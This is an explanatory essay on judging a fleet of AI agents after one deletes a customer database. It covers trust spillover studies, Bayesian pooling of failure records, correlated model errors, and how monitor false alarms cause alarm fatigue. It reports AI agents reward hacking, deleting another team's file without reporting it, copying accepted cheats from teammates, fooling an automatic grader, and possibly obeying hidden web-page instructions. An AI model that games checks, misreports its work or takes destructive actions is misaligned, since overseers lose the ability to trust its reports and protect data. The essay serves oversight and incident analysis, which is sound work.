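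How people describe an incident may also affect how far distrust spreads. In another study, participants read that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated benefits, then rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The ratings were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. Colleagues who hear that "an AI agent deleted the database" may therefore worry about more of the fleet than colleagues who hear that one company's product did.

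### From one bad AI to all AIs

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included a comparison group that read about no wrongdoing, which Longoni and colleagues lacked. Participants read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupts its co-workers. In the other, it follows standard procedure to download a program it needs. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and assistants of its kind were to act immorally.

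In the first experiment, with 720 people, chatbot assistants in general scored 2.74 after the harmless story and 3.93 after the sabotage. Human assistants scored 2.67 and 3.49, and the two increases did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans. The rating for AIs rose from 2.51 to 3.61, while the rating for humans barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15.

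In the first experiment, the rating for chatbots in general rose about 60% as much as the rating for the guilty chatbot. In the second, where the group was all AIs, it rose about 40% as much. People therefore distinguished the culprit from the rest, but blame still spread substantially, even to systems that had nothing in common with Ezal except being AI.

Manoli and colleagues call the second result a double standard, but participants' starting opinions suggest a simpler explanation. People already thought humans fairly likely to behave badly, so they learned little from one more bad human. They thought better of AIs, so their opinion had further to fall. Even after the sabotage, they rated AIs as less likely than humans to act immorally. The scenario also involved deliberate harm, whereas the agent that deleted the customer database made a mistake while doing its assigned job. People may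 generalise differently from incompetence than from malice.

*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) gave people several tasks with different algorithms to test whether poor performance by one would make them less willing to use unrelated ones. Biswas and colleagues, who review the work, report that it did. Richardson and colleagues propose that a failure lowers people's belief in what humans and AI can achieve together, which would explain why people become less willing to use even algorithms that do different jobs. The study is a short conference paper based on a survey experiment, so it adds only modest evidence that distrust spreads.

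All this evidence about AI comes from people who read a story or did a brief online task. None of them had supervised the systems for months or had 300 requests waiting. An engineer who has read thousands of an agent's commands can weigh that experience against the news of another agent's failure, which might limit how far distrust spreads.

### When distrust stays with the culprit

Lopez and colleagues measured both what people thought and what they did. In their experiment, 82 students set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either manually or by handing a room to an automated assistant. The automation worked perfectly in every room during the first half, but only 60% of the time in one room during the second half. Some students used a single voice assistant for the whole house, and the others used four, each with its own name and voice.

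Students with a single assistant voice changed their trust ratings for all four rooms, while students with four voices lowered theirs only for the faulty room. Yet both groups cut back their use of automation only in the faulty room. The AI studies mostly measured ratings, so their results may overstate how far distrust spreads in behaviour. However, the stakes for the students were low, and they learned after each trial how it had gone. After a more serious failure, such as a lost database, people might be less willing to keep using a system they had begun to doubt.

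The result also suggests that giving agents separate names and voices could help engineers judge them separately. That might be useful for the ten agents that run on another model, but it could mislead engineers about the 30 copies, which would look independent even though they share a model and instructions. Whether one copy's failure should count against all 30 depends on what they share.

Professional experience may also limit the spread. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research in which pilots' trust in one drone could affect their trust in the whole system, but experienced pilots could still tell reliable drones from unreliable ones. The six engineers resemble pilots more than they resemble online survey participants, so they may not come to distrust the whole fleet.

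When a human made the mistake, people also lost trust mainly in the human. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) combined a medical study of 166 people with earlier data from 157 people on academic advising. In the medical study, participants imagined having an ultrasound scan. Sometimes the technician made an error and then corrected it, in some versions with an AI's help. Errors lowered trust in the human experts in both settings. Trust in the AI changed comparatively little, and the effect on trust in the human and AI as a team was not significant. Where the AI helped correct the error, participants had little reason to blame it. They might have trusted it less if it had let the error through.

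### When AI models do the checking

Distrust can also spread when the engineers leave the checking to an AI reviewer. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured how AI models check their teammates before and after one of them fails.

Four agents play a series of survival games. To escape, one of them must submit a correct four-part password, and each part is the answer to an arithmetic puzzle. An agent knows only its own puzzle. For the others, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round an agent has three choices:

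- It can pass.
- It can check a teammate's puzzle by paying one of its four coins to see the puzzle and solve it.
- It can submit a password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape. If it is wrong, the agent that submitted it dies.

If nobody submits, the game eliminates one surviving agent at random. An agent that escapes scores its remaining coins, and one that dies scores nothing.

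Three of the four agents run on the model under test. The fourth follows a script, so Chen could decide when it gave a wrong answer. Some models check more than others by default, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. If a model checks less with memory than without it, Chen counts the difference as trust. The table shows the average number of checks per game and the share of them made on the scripted teammate.

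| Model | Checks: no memory | Checks: teammate always right | Checks: after one failure in game 1 | Share aimed at that teammate: no memory | Share: after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 20% |
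| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 26% | 22% |

With a teammate who was always right, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60–85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checking less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. When the teammate failed in the first game, some models cut their checking less. When it failed after three good games, models that had cut back started checking again. If the teammate erred in games 4 and 5, Opus averaged 2.5 checks in the games where the teammate was right, compared with 1.3 if the teammate never erred. For Sonnet, the averages were 2.9 and 2.2.

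Of the four stronger models in Chen's paper, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed a much larger share of their extra checks at the teammate that had failed. Opus and Sonnet did not, and Chen describes them as rechecking the whole team, including teammates that had never erred.

Chen's averages complicate that division, because the culprit's share of checks can rise while checks of everyone else rise too. Multiplying the innocent teammates' share by the total number of checks gives a rough count of how often they were checked. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that count rose from about 0.6 a game with a reliable teammate to 2.0 after the early failure, the largest increase among the four models. It rose from about 1.2 to 1.6 for Opus and from 0.4 to 0.6 for GPT-5.1, but did not rise for Sonnet. Gemini 3.1 Pro singled out the culprit more than usual, but it also checked the others about three times as often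 as it did with a reliable teammate.

Some of this spread may occur because agents don't know which teammate failed. An agent gets no notice when a teammate gives a wrong answer, so it has to infer the failure from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a teammate that submitted a wrong password. When the scripted teammate failed in both of the first two games, even Opus and Sonnet aimed more than half of their checks at it, apparently because the second failure in a row made clear which teammate was at fault. The engineers could try to focus an AI reviewer's checks in the same way after a single failure by telling it which agent failed and how.

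The timing of failures also mattered. After two failures in a row, in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit. After failures in games 1 and 5, the share was only 24%, although the second failure was more recent. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Both models made nearly the same total number of checks under either schedule, so clustering changed whom they checked. It also kept their attention on the culprit for longer. Over the last three games, Opus still aimed 55% of its checks at the culprit, which had not erred since game 2. Chen suggests that the models carry a short running summary from game to game, and that two failures in a row are easily summarized as evidence that the teammate is unreliable. That is plausible, but Chen did not test it by changing the summaries.

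Heavy checking did not make the agents safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most checks and scored lowest in all six scenarios. In the scenarios with failures, 99% of its agents' deaths came in rounds when nobody submitted a password. GPT-5.1 scored highest in all six. The ranking of the other models depended on how often the teammate failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.1 when the teammate was reliable but lost about half its score after two early failures in a row, while Sonnet scored lower with a reliable teammate but lost little after the failures. However, the game penalizes delay. A reviewer that checks as often as Flash might do better where an approval can destroy a database and waiting delays work by an hour.

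The experiment was small. Chen ran each failure schedule ten times per model and the version with a reliable teammate only five times, and treats the comparisons between models as descriptive. The puzzles involved one- and two-digit arithmetic, and the scripted teammate never responded to what the others did. Newer releases have surpassed all six models, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would behave as a reviewer.

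The engineers may find the method more useful than the ranking. Chen points out that operators can see from agents' logs which agent checks which. If the engineers use an AI reviewer, they could count how often it checked each of the 40 agents in the weeks before and after the deletion. The counts would show whether it had begun to check the 39 others more, and whether those checks had left it less time for the agents that held the shared password.

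## When should one failure lower confidence in the whole fleet?

One agent's failure is evidence about another agent only if the same thing could make both fail. Longoni and colleagues found that people tend to assume AI systems are much alike, but the engineers can check how alike their own 40 agents are. A flaw in a shared model, set of instructions or permission puts every agent that uses it at risk, whereas a damaged file that only one agent opened, for example, puts only that agent at risk.

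### The same record, counted two ways

Suppose the engineers expect a new agent to fail at 1% of its tasks, and give that belief the weight of 100 imagined tasks. Statisticians write this as Beta(1, 99), for one failure and 99 successes. By Bayes' rule, after f failures in n real tasks, the estimated failure rate is

(1 + f) / (100 + n)

The 40 agents now run 50 tasks each, and the only failure in those 2,000 tasks is the deleted database.

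If the agents' failure rates are unrelated, the engineers should judge each agent on its own 50 tasks. The estimated failure rate is then 2/150, or 1.3%, for the agent that failed and 1/150, or 0.67%, for every other agent. If all 40 agents are copies with the same failure rate, the engineers should pool their records, which gives an estimate of 2/2,100, or about 0.1%, for every agent, including the one that deleted the database.

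| | Agent that failed | Each of the other 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rates, just before the failure | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| Separate rates, after it | 1.33% | 0.67% |
| One common rate, just before the failure | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| One common rate, after it | 0.10% | 0.10% |

If all copies have the same failure rate, the deletion doubles the estimate for the whole fleet, but the estimate is still far lower than with separate rates. This is because each copy's successful tasks, like the deletion, are evidence about every other copy. An engineer who counts the deletion against every copy but credits each with only its own 50 tasks would estimate a rate of 1.3% for the whole fleet, which is 14 times too high.

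Now suppose that one of the invented fleet's 30 copies deleted the database. Pooling within each group gives an estimated failure rate of 2/1,600, or 0.13%, for the copies and 1/600, or 0.17%, for the ten agents on the other model, which have never failed. By this estimate, the ten look slightly riskier than the copy that failed, only because they have done less work.

Completely separate failure rates are also hard to believe, because they imply about 14 failures in the next 2,000 tasks from a fleet that has just had one. Unless the engineers were very sure of their 1% figure, so many tasks without a failure should lower the failure rate they expect from agents in general. Most real fleets probably fall somewhere between agents with unrelated failure rates and agents that all share the same rate.

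### How much different models have in common

Researchers have mostly used exam questions to study shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Across another 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In that larger set, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies.

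Other studies have also found that different models tend to fail in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For nearly every question, at least one model gave the right answer, but a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated financial markets and found that two highly capable models from different companies failed in more similar ways than two weak models from the same company.

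Counting suppliers is therefore a poor way to judge how independent a fleet's agents are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested a different measure on 38 models. They used file compression on pairs of responses to estimate how much structure the two texts shared beyond their length and mix of characters. Models whose responses had less in common tended to share fewer wrong answers, though the association was modest. When groups of five models voted, those chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

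These studies mainly measure whether models make the same mistake when both are wrong. The engineers also need to know how often agents are wrong together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation between agents' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the agents are always right or wrong together. It averaged 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different models. If N agents have an error correlation of ρ, they are worth

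N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Ten agents on one model are worth about 1.4. Begin and colleagues ran up to 40 copies of one model, and the number hardly changed.

This makes the copies' shared clean record weaker evidence, because the pooled estimate treats 2,000 tasks as 2,000 separate tests. If 40 copies had all run the same 50 tasks, a correlation of 0.68 would make their record equivalent to about 73 separate tests. The reduction is smaller when agents do different work, as they usually do. The models were also small, and their questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlation. Still, a second copy is likely to be a weak check on the first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that agents on one model tend to share blind spots and are less able to correct each other.

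### One specification, many programs

An experiment with coding agents comes closer to the engineers' situation. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a famous 1986 study in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The new experiment used five coding tools running 23 models, and each pairing of tool and model wrote the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random tests.

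Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 programs on a million further inputs. Twenty-seven never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such cases. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry error. They drew the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which the task called for. A few others mishandled an ambiguous passage about angles. The same faults appeared across tools and languages.

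A shared cause can lie in the task itself. If the engineers' instructions describe the test system ambiguously, agents on both models may misread them the same way, and switching models wouldn't remove the problem.

Different agents still gave some protection. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a less encouraging result from 224 programming problems, where a vote among five programs brought less than half the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. An agent on another model is therefore more useful evidence than another copy, but it isn't fully independent evidence.

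### Some models fail far more often than others

Models can make similar mistakes but differ greatly in how often they make them. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a check or reaches a goal by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

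Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and, as Faisal reports, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An engineer who catches an agent on Gemini 3.8 Flash cheating has therefore learned almost nothing about how often an agent on Astra cheats. She has also learned little about Gemini 3.8 Flash, because she should have expected it to cheat. She can't judge a model by its maker either, because the rates for the three Google models range from 8% to 63%.

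A failure that occurs at a low rate can still occur in many models. The Decoder reported that every frontier model Britain's AI Security Institute tested had tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor used to detect cheating may have missed some. After one agent cheats, engineers have reason to check every agent for cheating, but they should start with a different expected rate for each model.

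Models can also inherit faults from one another. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how some OpenAI models learned in training to keep mentioning creatures. Their outputs then became training material for new models, and several of those picked up the same habit. The habit was harmless, but models with different version numbers could share a dangerous flaw for the same reason.

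### When agents copy the failure

A failed agent is a clue to how the others might behave, and if agents can read each other's work, the failed agent can also influence that behavior.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a wrong test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. On the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents who saw a cheat marked "accepted" in a file of their teammates' work, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

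A failure can spread to other agents even after someone catches it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared file cheated too. In another, a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than after.

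Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap could be because neighbours worked on the same problem, but the experiments that changed only the shared file support copying as a cause.

Shared instructions also affected cheating. When the instructions included a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated, although these agents had a team file, which was empty. Thousands of tasks completed without cheating under the old instructions would have given no warning of the increase.

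The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. In the invented fleet, a cheat might therefore spread quickly among the 30 copies but not among the ten agents on another developer's model, or the reverse.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and agents had a strong reason to copy it because honest work could not pass the faulty test. Failures that look like successes, such as a disabled test or a bypassed approval step, are more likely to spread than the database deletion, which no other agent would see as a job well done. tbreak, a technology site, describes such a case in a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to fool the automatic grader, and the trick spread through a shared library and helped to clear the last 34 problems in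 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected but had no way to stop it.

After a real incident, it may be hard to tell whether agents copied a failure from each other or share a weakness. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that passed exploits to each other on a message board. They probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. To tell the difference, engineers would need to check when each agent read the others' work and what it had tried before that.

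### What the count leaves out

The estimate of 0.1% treats every task as equally informative about the next one. Suppose that only ten of the fleet's 2,000 tasks involved using a password that also opened live data to clear out a system, and that one of those ten ended in the deletion. The same formula gives 2/110, or 1.8%, for that kind of task, about 19 times the estimate for tasks in general. If the engineers' starting belief deserved the weight of only ten imagined tasks, the estimate would be 5.5%. With so few relevant tasks, the estimate depends heavily on that starting belief, and the 1,990 successful documentation and routine coding tasks hardly help to refine it.

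A program can easily pass many tests and still have a rare fault. All 48 missile programs had passed 200 tests, but 21 later failed. A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has about a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

The count also treats every failure as equally serious. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, none of them verified. An AI classifier rated 41% as causing no real damage and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Public reports are a biased sample, so these shares may be far from accurate for agents in general. But a team that expects two failures in its next 2,000 tasks still needs to know how serious they will be, because it can tolerate two badly formatted files but not two lost databases.

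Finding the cause can change the estimate much more than another month of counting failures. The engineers could rebuild the test system with a dummy database behind the same password and give the same clean-up job to other agents. If the copies delete the dummy in 12 of 20 runs, a copy in that situation is more likely than not to do it again, whatever its record elsewhere. If they never delete it, the cause is probably specific to the original run, although 20 runs would miss a fault that appears one time in ten about 12% of the time. Running the job on the ten other agents would show whether they have the same weakness.

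Until they have an answer, the engineers can make a rough estimate. Say they think there is a 30% chance that the copies share the cause, and that a shared cause would lead to a deletion in one clean-up job out of five. The risk of a deletion in each copy's next clean-up job is then 6%, plus any risk from other causes. This is high enough to justify checking all such jobs by hand, even though the fleet's overall estimate is 0.1%.

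### Which agents the engineers should check

The engineers should check every agent that the cause could reach, and what they look for depends on the cause.

| Cause of the failure | Agents to check | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness in the model | All agents on that model, then a sample on other models | Behaviour when given the same task |
| Shared instructions | All agents with the same text, on any model | The wording, and recent work that relied on it |
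| A shared permission | All agents that hold it | Access lists and recent uses of that access |
| A cheat in shared files or messages | All agents that could have read it | Work done since they read it |
| A damaged file or a mistaken request that only one agent received | The agent that received it | That task and anything that used its output |

A weakness in the model usually affects the most agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that when many applications run on one model, a fault in that model can spread to all of them. In a fleet of 30 copies, engineers should be slow to call an odd decision a one-off. If one copy ignored an instruction for no apparent reason, the other 29 could probably do the same at about the same rate. A cause is local only if it is something the other agents don't have, such as a particular file, a request or a fault in one computer.

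Some failures have causes outside the fleet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, distinguishes dependence on a single supplier from an outside trigger that causes losses in otherwise unconnected systems. A web page with hidden malicious instructions could be such a trigger. If one agent followed those instructions, the engineers should check every agent that visited the page, including those on the other model.

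The engineers can check every agent without reading all of its work. The deletion had at least two causes: a password that gave access to the live system, and an agent's decision to use it without checking which system it opened. For the password, the engineers can list the agents that hold it and withdraw it from all of them, which might take an hour. For the decision, they need to test the agent's copies on similar jobs and read the fleet's other recent delete commands. They have no reason, from either cause, to reread the documentation that the other agents wrote that week.

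## Why do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Withdrawing the shared password removes one known cause. The engineers will probably also want their monitor to catch harmful commands with any cause, and the obvious way is to make it more sensitive. That can leave the fleet less safe, because a more sensitive monitor also raises more false alarms, and the engineers may miss more real alarms among them than the new setting adds.

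### How a more sensitive monitor can stop fewer harmful actions

Suppose the fleet takes 100,000 actions in ten days, 100 of which would do harm, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. It would flag 90 harmful actions and 4,995 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, would be real.

The share of alarms that are real is the monitor's positive predictive value. If b is the base rate, h the share of harmful actions the monitor flags and f the share of harmless actions it flags, the positive predictive value is

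hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

When b, the share of actions that are harmful, is tiny, harmless actions so outnumber harmful ones that even a small false-alarm rate f makes most alarms false. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that the share of alarms that are real is often low even for very sensitive detectors set to raise an alarm only on strong evidence.

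After the deletion, the engineers change the setting so that the monitor catches 97% of harmful actions, but it now also flags 15% of harmless ones. Suppose the reviewers used to respond properly to 90% of real alarms, and the many false alarms reduce this to 50%.

| In 100,000 actions | Original setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged, of 100 | 90 | 97 |
| Harmless actions flagged, of 99,900 | 4,995 | 14,985 |
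| All alarms | 5,085 | 15,082 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Real alarms that reviewers respond to | 90% | 50% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 81 | about 48 |

The change adds 9,997 alarms, of which seven are real. Each of the six engineers would get about 250 alarms a day instead of about 85, or one every two minutes of an eight-hour day. The drop to 50% is an assumption, but the new setting stops fewer harmful actions than the old one if reviewers respond to fewer than 84% of real alarms.

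### Matching the response to the odds

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect, and Breznitz wrote a book about it, *Cry Wolf* (1984). Later experiments measured how closely people's responses follow how often an alarm is right. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye coordination task while aircraft cockpit alarms went off. The alarms were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were real, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

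Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they turn out to be real, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell real alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are real, a person who responds to a random quarter makes the right choice 62.5% of the time and misses three-quarters of the real emergencies. A person who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. If 1.8% of alarms are real, an engineer who matched that rate would respond to one or two of the 90 real alarms.

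*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested alarms with a wider range of reliability. In the study, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm flagged containers that might hold a faulty product. The share of alarms that were real ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on the group. Students had five seconds to send the container back or let it pass. They couldn't inspect it, and they also had to do sums for another task. They won two points for each right decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

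In the three groups where at most half of the alarms were real, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Under the experiment's scoring, ignoring alarms was the best policy whenever fewer than half were real. It also seemed to help with the other task, as students in these groups completed more of the sums. Manzey and colleagues therefore describe the cry-wolf effect as a rational choice under such conditions, though not a safe one. A miss and a false alarm counted equally against a student's score, but they are seldom equally harmful outside the experiment.

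### When people can check the alarm

The effect nearly vanished when people could check whether an alarm was real. Manzey and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 students who could open an image of the container, which took about eight seconds in all and stopped them from working on the sums. Even when only 10% of alarms were real, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored as many as 90%. Students in this 10% group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 87% in the group whose alarms were real 90% of the time.

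Students were more willing to risk a false alarm than a miss, even though they lost two points for either. When 90% of alarms were real, many sent containers back unchecked and accepted that one in ten would be fine. When 10% were real, they could have ignored every alarm and been wrong just as rarely, but they kept checking. Checking reduced how much other work they did. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were real, students completed about 61 sums in each half of the session, compared with about 75 among students who couldn't check.

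Making the check slower barely changed this. In a version where a full check took about 14 seconds, only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. Workload mattered more. When Manzey and colleagues added another task, people handled the alarms differently. Bliss and Dunn had also found in 2000 that extra work strengthened the cry-wolf effect.

The engineers can also check alarms by reading the command and working out what it would do. They may therefore not simply stop responding, and an assumed fall to 50% may be too pessimistic for a team with time to look. But their alarms are real far less often than those in any of these experiments. The students also worked for less than half an hour after practice, and knew in advance how often the alarm was right.

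An alarm is worth checking if, on average, the check saves more time than it takes. Suppose an engineer needs two minutes to check an alarm and always recognises a harmful command. At the original setting, 1.8% of alarms are real, so checking saves time overall if the average harmful command would do damage equivalent to more than about two hours of work. At the more sensitive setting, the damage has to exceed about five hours of work. Losing a customer database would do far more damage than that, while a badly named file would take much less than two hours to fix. An engineer who dismisses alarms unread may therefore be making a sensible decision about most of them but a serious mistake about a few.

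### When an alarm is worse than none

False alarms can do damage even when people respond to nearly every correct alert. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment with a hard-to-read gauge, students whose aid often raised false alarms still responded to 93% of its correct alerts, though slowly. They also agreed with 35% of its false alarms, so double-checking the gauge often failed to reveal the mistake.

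Overall, these students did worse at spotting gauge failures than students who had no aid. They took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.82 seconds for the unaided group. The aid that missed most failures did less harm. Students who used it took an average of 0.88 seconds, and their accuracy was not significantly worse than the unaided group's. They watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures the aid missed.

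Researchers disagree about whether false alarms generally reduce reliance as well as compliance, as they did in that experiment. Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts may simply disrupt people's attention. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, also tested whether the two responses are independent, and Manzey and colleagues count it among the studies that found they are not. Yet in Manzey and colleagues' own first experiment, students trusted the alarm's silence however many false alarms they had heard, as long as the silence was usually right. This difference may be because those students had no gauge to check if they doubted the silence.

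A small drop in reliance could help the engineers, since someone who doubts the monitor may read a few unflagged commands. But the more sensitive setting cuts the number of harmful actions that pass without an alarm from ten to three, so an unflagged command is more likely to be safe than before. If false alarms push the engineers to read unflagged commands, they will spend more time where the risk has gone down. The experiments with several gauges also showed that false alarms from one aid can lower trust in the aids beside it.

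### One alarm every eight minutes

Hospitals have had this problem for decades. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors tracked 461 patients and produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

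Four nurse scientists then reviewed 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems, using the stored heart traces and other readings. They judged 88.8% to be false. One patient produced 45% of these alarms because the heart signal was weak in most of the wires the monitor read. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on that patient. Brushing teeth could also produce a trace that looked like a dangerous rhythm. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* puts the false-alarm rate for such monitors at 86% to 99.5%.

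Many of the real alarms needed no action either. The nurses confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm. One patient accounted for 334 of them, and an implanted device ended each of those episodes. Of the other 168, 12 lasted the 30 seconds that would call for treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, five of whom died. A nurse who had learned from experience to expect the rhythm to stop by itself would have been right for more than nine in ten of the 168 alarms.

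Monitor settings caused some of the excess alarms. One patient had a lasting irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, but the monitor sounded an alarm above 130 and nobody adjusted that threshold. It produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Similarly, a monitor that flags every delete command would raise many needless alarms about an agent whose job is deleting temporary files.

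Some staff respond by silencing alarms without looking at the patient, or disabling them permanently. This is disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. American regulators have warned of deaths after staff silenced alarms. In 2010, a patient at a prestigious hospital died after several alarms sounded for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

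Drew and colleagues counted alarms but not nurses' responses, so their data measure the alarm burden but not how many real alarms staff missed because of it. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review published in March 2026, gives some evidence on responses. Of the 48 studies it found that examined alerts from wearable monitors, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In some studies, staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have signalled a patient getting worse, and in others they deliberately switched alarms off.

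### Are people tired, or are they right?

The experiments with students suggest that people ignore alarms because they learn how little information alarms carry, not because they wear out, as the term "alarm fatigue" implies. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate such explanations using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York.

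The clinics' software showed reminders, which recommended care such as a vaccination, and drug alerts, which warned of allergies or dangerous combinations. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians also received about 1,000 drug alerts a year, typically accepting fewer than 1%.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore reminders, and the results favored too much information of too little value over fatigue from repeated exposure. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them and when more were repeats. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept any given one. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder about the same patient in the same year, was associated with a 10%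 lower chance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. If repeated exposure wears clinicians out, they should accept a new reminder often at first and less often as the months pass. Only one of the six new reminders studied showed that pattern. It was for flu vaccination, and patients seen late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

Once clinicians had dismissed a drug alert for a patient, they dismissed later repeats of it 99.9% of the time. They may have been careless, or they may have already considered the drug combination and had no need to do so again. Nobody reviewed the study's 1.5 million alerts to see which dismissals were justified, so the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

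Six reminders are also too few to rule out fatigue, especially among people who already dismissed hundreds of alerts a month. In a trial by Embi and Leonard, cited by Ancker and colleagues, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence on alert volume is also mixed. An influential review of drug alerts found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them, but found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

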